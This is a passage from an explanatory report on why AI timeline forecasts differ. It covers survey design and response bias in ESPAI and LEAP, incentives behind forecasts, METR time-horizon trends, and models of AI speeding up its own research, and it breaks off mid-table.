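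This 17-year difference can't explain why LEAP's experts forecast AGI so much later than the AI safety leaders, although the gap between the two groups is also 17 years. LEAP's panelists also gave a year for AGI, and that format produces earlier dates in ESPAI. The experiment does show that many researchers don't have a stable forecast for a survey to record. Adamczewski acknowledges that a purist might call expert opinion on this "undefined or unstable".

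How the organizers process the survey answers also affects the forecast, though some steps matter much less than others. They fit a gamma distribution, a lopsided bell curve, to each person's three answers. This curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it can match two of the answers exactly but often misses the third. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. Adamczewski replaced these curves with ones that pass through all three points, and the combined forecast hardly changed because most of the original fits were acceptable.

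The method of combining answers has a larger effect, especially for full automation. For 2080 and 2100, many people answer near 0% and many near 100%, so an average of about 50% is far from nearly everyone's answer. Using the median probability instead of the mean gives a lower chance in the early years and a higher one later, which makes the forecast look more confident.

The published charts can also make researchers seem to agree more than they do. The narrow band around the average curve shows how precisely the survey measures the average, not how much researchers disagree. When Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks and occupations, the middle half of researchers gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048.

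### Removing the condition from LEAP's date

LEAP's median forecast for AGI is 2050 on the condition that it arrives before 2100, and about 2057 without that condition. Because the chance of arrival before 2100 is 80%, the unconditional median is the year when the conditional forecast reaches 62.5% (50% divided by 80%). The 2057 estimate assumes that the conditional probability grows at a steady rate between 2050 and 2065.

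That steady rate is an assumption, but it doesn't matter much. A lognormal curve, which puts more of the probability in the earlier years, gives about 2056, and any curve through the same two points must give a year between 2050 and 2065. Removing the condition therefore increases the gap between LEAP's AGI date and ESPAI's HLMI date from 8 years to about 15.

A bigger problem is that the 80% and the 2050 are medians from separate questions. Three invented panelists show how far off this can make the result:

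| Panelist | Chance of AGI before 2100 | Median date if it arrives before 2100 | Chance by 2050 if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 95% | 2035 | 80% | 76% |
| Ben | 80% | 2070 | 20% | 16% |
| Chloe | 50% | 2050 | 50% | 25% |

The group's medians are 80% and 2050, as in LEAP. The median overall chance by 2050 is only 25%, but the shortcut of multiplying 80% by 50% gives 40%. The shortcut can also give too low a figure. If Ana had Chloe's dates, Ben had Ana's and Chloe had Ben's, the group medians would stay the same, but the median overall chance would be 47.5%. The 2057 date is a reasonable estimate, but the exact answer requires multiplying separately for each panelist and then taking the median.

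### How a share of votes became a probability

In November 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published its first LEAP report, by Murphy and colleagues. One question described "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" scenarios for the state of AI at the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could handle about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. In the rapid scenario, AI could write novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and do years of research in days or weeks.

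The institute asked panelists what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. But the institute reported these percentages as probabilities, writing that the average expert saw "a 23% chance" of the rapid scenario.

The first public criticism, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025), argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that even the slow scenario involved a great deal of progress, so anyone who expected AI to stall had no scenario to choose. It also argued that the options might push everyone toward faster forecasts. Connacher Murphy, who co-wrote the report, replied that the slow scenario also covered slower outcomes because respondents were asked about the "best matching" scenario,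 and that some people, by contrast, thought the slow scenario had already happened. Murphy agreed to add the "best matching" wording to the report.

In the discussion that followed, Bouchard raised the problem with the probabilities. Suppose one panelist is 51% sure that 30% of the panel will choose the slow scenario, and another is 99% sure of it. Both would answer 30%, so their answers don't show how likely they think anything is. Similarly, predicting that a candidate will win 55% of the vote is very different from giving the candidate a 55% chance of winning.

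Murphy defended the original presentation. No measurement can settle which of three long descriptions best matches the world, so the institute planned to treat the panel's later judgment as the answer, which would also let it reward accurate forecasts. The expected vote share matches the probability of a scenario if everyone on the panel will agree in 2030. A panelist who sees a 23% chance of the rapid scenario should then expect an average vote share of 23%, because the share will be 100% with probability 0.23 and zero otherwise. But a panelist who is certain that opinion will split, with 23% choosing rapid, gives the same answer while seeing no chance that rapid wins the most votes. Even in the unanimous case, a panelist who gave the most likely vote share instead of the average would have to answer zero.

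The institute accepted the criticism after another forum user, titotal, took up the argument. By 2 December it had corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will say the rapid scenario matches best. It made the same change to *Introducing LEAP*, its announcement on the forum. Titotal published a full explanation of the error four days later.

The complaint about the three scenarios is harder to settle, because the institute would have to try a different set and compare the answers. Bouchard pointed to an earlier survey by the institute as a warning. When people gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median was 5%. When they gave it as "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Murphy answered that this was a problem with measuring very small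 probabilities. That seems right, and the scenario forecasts were nowhere near that small, but the choice of scenarios could still have had a more modest effect.

The institute avoided this mistake in LEAP's 2026 question about AGI by asking for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists. That either happens or doesn't, so the 80% is a genuine probability. But it is the probability that experts will agree, and people who agree completely about the technology could still disagree about how soon a panel will recognize it as AGI.

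## Who gets asked, who answers and what they stand to gain

Two groups can answer the same question honestly, from the same public evidence, and still give dates decades apart because different kinds of people joined each one. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 AI researchers have short timelines. A community, perhaps an online forum or a new research field, attracts 10% of them but only 2% of the other 800. It then has 20 members with short timelines and 16 without, so 56% of its members expect AGI soon, compared with 20% of all researchers, even though nobody persuaded anyone to change their view.

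Suppose one in five researchers has short timelines, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. If they are five times as likely as other researchers to join a group, the odds among its members rise to 1.25, meaning 56% of members have short timelines. If those members are also twice as likely to answer a survey about AGI, the odds double to 2.5, and 71% of the answers come from them. Selection can happen when organizers decide who is eligible, when they send invitations, when people reply and when some drop out later. Modest effects at each step can multiply into a large one, or they can cancel out.

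Organizers' choices about whom to survey have mattered since the early surveys. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes where Müller and Bostrom recruited for the survey they ran in 2012 and 2013. One group had attended a conference on the theory of AI, where many participants doubted claims of easy progress. Another came from conferences devoted to building AGI. An "expert" median from these groups depends on how many people from each conference reply.

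### The AI Impacts survey

AI Impacts invites people to its survey because they have published, not because it thinks they are experts on the future. For the 2024 round of the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), it emailed 19,874 addresses and got 2,052 replies, or about 10%. After it removed people it had invited by mistake, 1,580 remained, according to Portfolio.

ESPAI's organizers think its publication rule probably leaves researchers at frontier companies underrepresented, because those companies publish less and less at the six venues the survey draws on. A researcher who joined OpenAI in 2021 and stopped publishing, for example, would not be invited. If such researchers tend to expect AGI sooner, ESPAI's 2042 date is later than the one AI researchers as a whole would give.

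When *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) presented the previous round, a commenter doubted that a survey with a 15% response rate could be trusted. The commenter argued that researchers who weren't worried about AI might not have opened the survey and would have given different answers.

A response rate of 10% or 15% is normal for a survey this size. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys in which the median response rate was 26%, but about 10% was typical for invitation lists above 20,000. A survey with a normal response rate can still have a large bias. Suppose 10% of the invited researchers replied, and half of them expect a milestone by 2040. The share among everyone invited could be anywhere from 5% to 95%, depending on what the other 90% think. The extremes are implausible, but ruling them out requires evidence about the people who didn't reply.

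AI Impacts has some evidence, mostly from 2023, about whether people's views affected who answered its survey. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so it gave people little reason to accept or decline because of their views on risk. About 15% of those who looked at the questions left without answering any, but 95% of those who answered at least one reached the end, so few people can have quit in protest at a particular question. This evidence doesn't cover people who never opened the email.

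The organizers also looked up demographic details for many non-respondents. Women were about two-thirds as likely as the average invitee to take part, but they made up about a tenth of those invited, so their lower response rate can't have changed the results much. People who had been undergraduates in Asia were 84% as likely to take part, and those who did expected HLMI earlier than other respondents. Correcting for their underrepresentation would make the overall forecast earlier.

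Other evidence points the opposite way. In the 2016 round, respondents had spent less time in the field and had fewer citations than non-respondents, and Murphy and colleagues note that such researchers were more optimistic about when HLMI would arrive. Sarma and colleagues warn more generally that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field. Nobody has worked out the net effect on ESPAI's dates.

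The strongest check for response bias uses the answers about risk. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines put the median chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 5%, the same as respondents overall, so keen AI safety researchers didn't produce that number. But AI Impacts doesn't report the same comparison for timelines, and a researcher could ignore the survey email because she finds AGI forecasts silly, without having any view on extinction.

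Katja Grace, who leads the survey, ran a tiny informal poll suggesting that perhaps 10% of non-respondents stay away because of their opinions, though she doubts it is that many. Even 10% would have a limited effect on the results. With a 10% response rate, people who stayed away for this reason would make up 9% of all invitees. If none of them expected the milestone by 2040, and half of everyone else did, the true share would be about 46% instead of 50%. People who are too busy to reply may also think differently from those who do, which is a larger danger and one that a poll about motives would not detect.

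Another problem is that surveys lose people between rounds. In 2019, researchers wrote to all 352 respondents from ESPAI's 2016 round, and 84 replied. The researchers could match only 49 of them to their earlier answers, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They found no statistically significant link between demographics and replying, but with so few people they could easily have missed one.

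### The LEAP panel

LEAP's organizers recruited the kinds of experts policymakers would likely consult. They invited highly cited computer scientists, economists who study AI, technical staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. They also took recommendations, asking each recommender to name two people they expected to agree with and two they expected to disagree with. This was a sensible precaution because people otherwise tend to recommend their friends.

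LEAP's full list had 4,013 experts, of whom 280 (7%) completed at least one survey. (Murphy and colleagues count 339 participants elsewhere in the paper, which would make it about 8%.) The rate was 11% for policy researchers but only 3.5% for people in industry. By contrast, 60 of the 67 invited superforecasters took part. LEAP's medians therefore reflect the views of nearly all the invited superforecasters but only a small minority of the experts.

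The organizers also compared invitees with the people who answered the first wave. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct resources to where they do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI. People with ties to it made up 14% of invitees but 28% of respondents, so they were about 2.4 times as likely to respond as other invitees. Staff of top AI labs made up 18% of invitees but 8% of respondents, so they were 0.4 times as likely to respond as other invitees.

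These are large effects. In a discussion of ESPAI's 2023 results, one commenter said the invitation was so vague that even a twofold difference in response rates based on people's views about risk would be surprising. LEAP's results make a difference of that size easier to believe, although LEAP measured affiliation instead of opinion and used a deliberately broad definition of a tie that covered anyone who works on AI safety.

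Pollsters usually correct for this by reweighting. If a group is twice as common among respondents as among invitees, each member's answer counts about half as much. When LEAP's organizers did this, the typical forecast didn't change, and the largest change for experts was less than 0.4 standard deviations. The surplus of effective altruists, at least, doesn't seem to have distorted the results much.

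But reweighting assumes that the lab employees who answered think like the ones who didn't. If the busiest people at OpenAI have the shortest timelines and never answer surveys, doubling the weight of their less busy colleagues won't make up for their missing answers. The published check also covers only the first three waves, all in 2025, but the AGI question came in 2026.

People drop out of panels too, even when paid $2,000 a year. The number of experts completing the Forecasting Research Institute's survey fell by 23% between the first and second waves, then by 4%. The institute's comparison of first-wave and eighth-wave answers could include only the people who had stayed, and those who left may have changed their minds differently.

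### Metaculus users and AI safety leaders

Metaculus has no invitation list, so nobody can calculate a response rate or compare respondents with people who declined. Everyone who contributed to its forecast for general AI chose to answer that question. Someone who expects AGI in four years has more reason to answer, and to keep her forecast up to date, than someone who thinks it is sixty years away and may not live to see her forecast scored. This could make the median forecast earlier, although the volunteers could also be unusually well informed.

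The AI safety leaders went through more filters than anyone else. They had to choose a career in reducing threats to human survival, get an invitation to the summit, attend, fill in the survey and agree to share their answers. People who think AGI is far away are less likely to choose that career. Researchers who worry mainly about AI's current harms, who often call themselves AI ethicists, would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security. Even among the attendees, those with shorter timelines tended to see a higher risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment, though the correlation was weak (−0.25).

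When the results came out, one critic objected that the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a set of ideas, given them memos by prominent members of the same circle, polled them, and then presented the results as what leaders in AI safety think. The organizers agreed that the event selected for people focused on existential risk. They thought the memos had mattered less, because many attendees had probably answered before reading them and attendees' votes soon determined which memos got attention.

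Another critic named five schools of thought outside the summit's main circle, including academic machine learning and the campaign to pause AI development. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five had decent representation. The median of 2033 is therefore a good summary of one influential circle's views, but it shouldn't be applied to everyone who works on AI safety.

### What people inside the companies can see

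Selection can explain why two groups' forecasts differ, but not which forecast is better. People who already expect AGI soon are more likely to apply for jobs at AI labs. Once there, they can use models months before the public can, and they learn which experiments worked. They might forecast shorter timelines because of the beliefs they arrived with, what they have seen since, or both.

Suppose a lab's employees have a median AGI forecast of 2031 and academics have a median of 2045. To find out why, researchers could ask new employees for a forecast before their first day and again a year later. If the new employees already said 2031 before they started, the gap comes from selection. If they moved from 2045 to 2031, they may have learned something, or they may have absorbed their colleagues' opinions.

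A model's release helps separate those last two explanations, because outsiders can then see much of what the insiders saw. If the model was the reason for the insiders' confidence, outsiders' forecasts should move toward theirs after they use it. If the gap persists over several releases, private evidence becomes a weaker explanation. A few months of early access is also hard to accept as justification for a fourteen-year difference in forecasts, unless insiders see a change in the speed of progress and not just the next model.

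Neither the existing surveys nor the 25 interviews by Field and colleagues can settle this. Murphy and colleagues found few significant differences between LEAP's industry experts and its computer scientists, economists and policy researchers, which is some evidence against a strong effect of working in industry. However, only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. Several panelists also skip questions when they have inside information, so LEAP's forecasts on those questions leave out people who know things the other panelists don't.

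### Money, attention and reputation

In her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam", Jessica Taylor, who had worked in AI safety research, argued that social and financial pressures were pushing people toward timelines that were too short. She wrote that businesses gain from exciting predictions, and that people who worry about the future put most of their effort into whatever seems urgent. She cited a survey in which, as one reader summarized it, 73% of technology executives expected the singularity within ten years.

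The essay set off a long argument on LessWrong, a forum where AI timelines are often discussed. Scott Alexander agreed that businesses were probably too optimistic, but he said that most of the people he knew with short timelines worked at nonprofits, and that many of the people Taylor criticized were professors. He also disliked the word "scam" because people might be honestly reporting reasoning that was unconsciously biased. Taylor replied that Bernie Madoff had run a pyramid scheme, though she didn't know how aware he was that he was lying.

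Company leaders have the most obvious motive to predict that AGI is close, because a chief executive who says so can raise money and recruit staff more easily than one who says it is forty years away. But someone who sincerely believed AGI was close would also start a company and try to raise billions, so you can't tell from the fundraising whether she believes it. Murphy and colleagues present their panel as free from the financial incentives that may distort industry leaders' public statements, which is mostly fair, although some of the panelists work for those leaders' companies.

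Another participant in the LessWrong discussion argued that nonprofits and universities have even more reason than businesses to call a technology dangerous, because they sell advice, and people want more advice when they are alarmed. AI safety groups certainly get more attention if disaster could be three years away. But a group that stakes its reputation on an early date looks foolish if the forecast proves wrong.

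A better defense of their focus on early dates comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt. In a paper quoted in the discussion, he argued that extra work on a problem does more good if the deadline turns out to be close, because fewer people will have had time to work on it. A safety group could therefore spend most of its time preparing for AGI in 2030 while thinking there is only a 20% chance of AGI by then. Outsiders, and over time its own staff, may mistake the group's priorities for its forecast.

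Academics have had reasons to favor long timelines. One commenter said that long timelines were the dominant view among AI researchers in 2019 and that the field associated short ones with hype. Many researchers feared losing credibility and funding if the excitement collapsed, especially those who had lived through the "AI winters", when earlier promises failed and funding fell. The commenter linked to statements by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Rodney Brooks that AGI was far away. Taylor accepted that there was pressure toward mainstream opinions, including medium and long timelines.

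Hinton and Bengio now expect much faster progress than they once did. It may have become safer to say so, but the models also got much better, so their change of mind doesn't show that fear of ridicule had held them back.

Critics of AI have audiences too, and a writer known for puncturing hype will find it hard to say that the hype was right. Taylor saw a different pressure on critics. She took the angry replies to Gary Marcus on Twitter as a sign that AI researchers discouraged public doubt about deep learning. Another reader thought they were annoyed because Marcus seemed to be claiming credit for ideas that others already held. A researcher whose tweet she had quoted said it was slightly out of context, and she added a note. He also said that Marcus himself tended to speak hopefully about AGI in the fairly near future. A critic can win an audience of skeptics by attacking one method without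 predicting that AGI is far off.

Some people stay out of the argument. Taylor wrote that she would have written a substantially different essay, or none, if she had thought the technical arguments for AGI soon had merit. Several readers replied that those best able to answer her might refuse, because explaining how two existing techniques could combine into AGI might help somebody build it. The public debate would then lack some of the arguments for short timelines, and outsiders would have to take them on trust.

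One reader suggested, as a compromise, that forecasters publish their probabilities and say how much of their view depends on reasons they won't share. That would help, but secrecy can also make people imagine evidence that doesn't exist. Another reader gave the example of the Soviet Union copying the American Space Shuttle. The official case for the shuttle made so little financial sense that Soviet planners wrongly assumed it had a secret use.

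### Why a motive doesn't refute a forecast

Suppose you think there is a 30% chance of AGI within five years, and the head of an AI company announces that it will arrive in that time. You guess that she would say this 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were false. Your estimate should then rise to about 34%. Now suppose the same statement comes instead from an expert with nothing to gain, who would say it 70% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false. Your estimate should then rise from 30% to 60%.

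Her motive therefore makes her statement nearly worthless as evidence, but it doesn't make AGI less likely than you thought before she spoke. Alexander made the same point with the slogan "reversed stupidity is not intelligence". Because of her motive, the opposite statement would be much stronger evidence. On the same numbers, if she told investors that AGI wasn't coming within five years, your estimate should fall from 30% to about 10%.

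Alexander's broader complaint was that someone could write an equally convincing essay about bias toward long timelines, or toward either American political party. Taylor disagreed. But showing that short timelines are *more* biased than long ones would require measuring the pressures on both sides, not just listing examples from one. Even a successful measurement would only show how much to discount what people say, and the forecast itself would still depend on evidence about AI.

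Six years later, one participant in the discussion returned to say she had been "way too bearish" about AI's practical and economic impact, though she wasn't talking about the date of AGI. The people promoting AI in 2019 had an obvious motive to exaggerate, but they were right that it was badly underrated. Discounting their views because of that motive would have led to a worse forecast of its impact.

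## Why the same evidence yields different dates

Even forecasters with nothing to gain would disagree about when AGI will arrive, because they have to decide which trend or piece of history to trust, how long the trend will last, and what result would count as AGI. Small differences in these choices can move a forecast by decades.

### From a 27-hour task to a year-long one

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It measures a model's "time horizon", the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person; AI agents that succeed usually finish several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and averages the times of their successful attempts. It then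 runs each model on each task six times, fits a curve showing how the success rate falls as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR's first paper on the subject, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025), put the best model's horizon at about 50 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Twenty months later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) put the best public models at 27 hours and the doubling time at about 3.6 months. If horizons had kept doubling every seven months, they would have reached only about six hours by then.

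A working month is about 167 hours, or 6.2 times the starting point of 27 hours, so a month-long task is log₂ 6.2 ≈ 2.6 doublings away.

| Task length | Doublings from 27 hours | Wait if doubling takes 3.6 months | Wait if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours (a working month) | 2.6 | 9 months (2027) | 18 months (2028) |
| 2,000 hours (a working year) | 6.2 | 22 months (2028) | 43 months (2030) |
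| 80,000 hours (a 40-year career) | 11.5 | 42 months (2030) | 81 months (2033) |

A career-long task is about 480 times as long as a month-long one, but at the current pace models would progress from month-long to career-long tasks in less than three years. People who expect that pace to continue therefore tend to have short timelines, whichever length they use as the threshold for AGI.

The starting point is uncertain too. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes a model whose horizon had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.7 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the current pace. METR has since added longer tasks because its old ones couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

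In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar for real work. In spring 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of about 16 hours at 50% success but only about 4 hours at 80%. METR replies that the two horizons have grown at similar rates. If that continues, requiring 80% success delays every date on the chart by the same amount, about seven months, which is the time the horizon takes to double twice.

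### Trends and the record of other technologies

Trend forecasters treat AI's own recent record as the best guide to its next few years. In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), the AI Futures Project guesses that extrapolating trends has worked better in the past than intuition alone. It notes, for example, that leading AI companies had revenue of about $20 billion a year, growing about 4.1-fold annually. Six more years of that growth would bring revenue to $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group admits there is "something silly" about this extrapolation, since every earlier fast-growing technology sector eventually leveled off. It still gives the result some weight because AI could in principle do every kind of work.

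People who reason from other technologies take the leveling off much more seriously. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and others to explain their forecasts. Economists who expected growth to stay near its historical rate pointed to slow adoption, infrastructure shortages and how earlier general-purpose technologies had affected the economy. Even very powerful technologies have taken decades to change national statistics.

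Each side has a decent reason for its choice. Trend forecasters can argue that older technologies are poor guides because AI already helps to build AI, whereas electricity never helped to design better power stations. Skeptics can reply that every boom looks exceptional to people living through it, and that nobody charts the technologies that stalled early. They can add that the trend forecasters' chart measures performance on tests, while the history of technology shows what happened when people tried to put inventions to use. Both sides could be right if one is forecasting a laboratory result and the other its effect on the economy.

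Forecasters disagree about whether the trend will last, and the data can't settle that yet. METR found that an exponential curve fit the horizons from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. But an S-shaped curve looks like an exponential until it starts to bend, so small differences in the early data imply very different ceilings. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) calculated early in the year that horizons were growing tenfold annually. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, as reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task, took up a sizable share of computing budgets. Tenfold annual growth means doubling every 3.6 months, so METR's November figure shows no slowdown so far.

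Most forecasters mix the two approaches, and their dates depend heavily on how much weight they give each. Suppose AGI has an 80% chance of arriving by 2033 if the trend holds, and a 10% chance if AI turns out like other technologies. Someone who thinks the trend is 60% likely to hold gets an overall chance of 52%, so her median is about 2033. Someone who thinks it is 30% likely to hold gets 31%, and his median could be decades later.

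### Whether success on tests carries over to real work

METR doesn't equate any particular horizon with AGI. It says its tasks are "cleaner" than most jobs because they come with full instructions and a program can score them. The human completion times it measured are also closer to those of a new hire or freelancer than to those of someone who knows the project. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* notes other differences that METR has acknowledged: the tasks involve no other people or AI agents to work with, and few require careful use of a scarce resource or carry a penalty for mistakes. METR expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

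Gregory Lewis makes a more basic objection in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* (2026). He argues that a higher score is good evidence that one model is better than another, but not of how much better, because a small increase in score could reflect a large gain in ability or almost none. If so, we don't know how large a gain in ability "6.2 doublings" on the chart represents, even though the figure is precise.

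METR has suggested that a horizon of tens of hours might be enough to substantially automate AI research, according to *The “Length” of “Horizons”*. Models have now reached that horizon on METR's tasks, yet people still direct the research at AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often its agents finish real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. A model with a 27-hour horizon on OpenAI's tasks would succeed at these well over half the time.

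Naam used such data to estimate that the horizon for real work at 80% success is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools, and about nine minutes at Google. Horizons extrapolated from general capability scores are 33 times longer than the OpenAI figure. If that gap were constant, it would amount to only five doublings, or 18 months at the current pace. But Naam says the gap is growing, which would mean that horizons for real work are lengthening more slowly.

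Whether it looks slow depends on the success rate. OpenAI's four percentages are enough for a rough version of METR's calculation, treating the two groups of tasks as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours:

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Doubling time | Month-long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months | 2029 |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months | 2041 |

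These numbers are too fragile to use as forecasts because each curve goes through only two points and the 80% horizons are far shorter than any task in the data. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) also notes OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate. Still, the same four percentages support a date of 2029 or 2041, depending only on how reliable the AI has to be. The choice of success rate changes the slope of the line here, whereas on METR's tasks it only shifts the line.

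A common explanation for why models do better on tests than at real work is that companies can train them most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress sped up mainly in programming and mathematics, which fit that description, and cautions that it may not have sped up as much in other work. METR's newer tests suggest the same. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But METR rated recent models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below" a year earlier.

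Checkable answers can't be the whole explanation. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* lists OpenAI's success rates by type of work. Agents managed 69% of communication tasks and 58% of analysis, but only 43% of research infrastructure. They did worst, at 25%, on code for running finished models, even though companies have trained them hardest on programming. The communication tasks may have been easier, or code inside a large company may depend on a lot of unwritten knowledge.

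### How Lifland and Erdil can agree on benchmarks

Two people can expect the same benchmark scores and still forecast AGI decades apart. Epoch AI, a research group, gives the example of Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil, co-founder of the company Mechanize. Lifland's median for AGI was around 2031 at the time of the comparison, while Erdil has publicly argued for timelines of several decades. According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between them is how much they think progress on benchmarks indicates progress toward AGI.

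Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to complete year-long software tasks in 2028. The first thinks the remaining problems, such as messy instructions and missing context, will take three more years, so she forecasts AGI in 2031. The second thinks the tests cover a small part of what workers do, and that AI has barely begun to improve at the rest, so he forecasts 2060. If AI does complete those tasks in 2028, both will have been right about that, and neither will have much reason to change their AGI date, which is why record scores rarely settle the disagreement.

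Data on how useful AI systems are would better distinguish between them, but so far it is mixed. According to OpenAI's figures, agents fail at many tasks that their benchmark scores suggest they could do. But people evidently find these systems worth paying for, since AI companies' revenue grew almost fivefold in 2025, faster than even a group of forecasters with short timelines had expected.

### Whether AI speeds up AI research

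Many short timelines depend on AI accelerating its own development. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) breaks this feedback loop into three steps. Better AI does more research work, the extra work adds to the total research effort, and the extra effort produces better AI. Any one of these steps can be weak enough to stop progress from accelerating.

Computing power is the main constraint on the second step. Suppose a research team spends 60% of its time writing code and 40% waiting for experiments. If AI made coding instant, the team would be only 2.5 times as fast, because the experiments would take as long as before. To go faster, it would need more chips, more skill at choosing experiments and learning from them ("research taste"), or research questions that need fewer experiments.

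Some economists hold a stronger view, that extra research labor makes little difference unless computing power grows with it. Davidson thinks recent events rule this out, because METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier and that its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup (recounted in Rodriguez, *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*). Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. If they are right, the case against a computing bottleneck is weaker than Davidson suggests. He also allows that computing power could become the bottleneck later, and that some new algorithms may emerge only at larger scales.

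The third step depends on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Suppose AI's capability doubles in six months, and each further doubling takes twice as much research as the last. If each doubling makes AI 2.5 times as productive at research, each one takes a fifth less time than the one before, so the next three take 4.8, 3.8 and 3.1 months. Any number of doublings would then fit within 30 months, so progress would keep accelerating until it hit a physical limit. If each doubling makes AI only 1.6 times as productive, each one takes a quarter more time than the one before, so the next three take 7.5, 9.4 and 11.7 months. Nobody has measured this productivity multiplier well enough to say whether it is above or below 2.

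Davidson now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did, but he is only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion will follow, and says it could still go either way. Even without one, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

The best evidence about research taste is a set of interviews at OpenAI described by Infobae. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, the researchers working on pretraining (the first stage of training) credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, some of them had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited it with key insights. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people for every idea they named. Several said that agents lack research taste, but one had "no confidence" that people would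 stay ahead for long. The sample is small, and people may misjudge where their ideas came from.

### Whether current methods are enough

In the AAAI survey, 76% of respondents doubted that scaling up current models would produce AGI. They were judging the models of spring 2025 or earlier, when the best time horizon was about an hour at most. Nobody has published a repeat of the survey for the models of late 2026.

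The current methods have also become harder to define. Marcus argues that many of the recent gains probably come more from tools around the models, such as programs that run and check code, than from scaling. He counts this as support for his view that language models need to be combined with other techniques. A forecaster with a short timeline could accept all of that, since companies can keep adding tools and the date depends on whether the combination works.

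In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 post, Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that one supposed limitation of AI after another had been overcome in the past ten years. He found two remaining ones plausible: AI can't keep learning on the job as people do, and it needs far more data than people do to learn something. The AAAI panel had also named the first. He thought it plausible that both would be solved within a few years, and he wasn't sure that AI needed either solved to speed up AI research dramatically. He and the panel could therefore agree on what AI lacks and still disagree on the date, because he thinks companies could automate AI research first and then use it to solve the remaining problems.

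### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Model turns opinions on all these questions into numbers. Its first stage forecasts the Automated Coder, an AI that can do all the coding at a leading AI company. The original version extends METR's trend to whatever horizon the user thinks this requires, then moves the date later to account for slower growth in chips and staff, and earlier to account for AI's help with research. The second stage runs until AI also has the research taste of the best human researcher. In the third, AI improves itself, and progress either speeds up dramatically or slows down until more computing power arrives. The program runs many times with different values for each assumption, producing a spread of dates. The group says data support only some of these values and the rest are intuitive guesses.

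METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that a guess about whether each doubling of the time horizon is easier or harder than the one before can move the forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. AI would reach career-long tasks in 42 months if every doubling took 3.6 months, in 25 months if each doubling took 10% less time than the last, and in 72 months if each took 10% more.

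The AI Futures Project favors the accelerating version because AI should eventually outperform people on tasks of any length, at which point the horizon would be infinite. This argument is reasonable about the long run, but it doesn't show that the acceleration has started.

By August 2026 the group doubted that any finite horizon corresponded to an Automated Coder, so Lifland and colleagues added methods based on revenue and on uplift (how much AI speeds up engineers). Kokotajlo's median estimates for a simple uplift model were a factor of 2 today, a threshold of 20, and five months for the amount above 1 to double. These give May 2028. Changing one number at a time gives the other rows:

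| Assumption changed | Wait from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 months | May 2028 |
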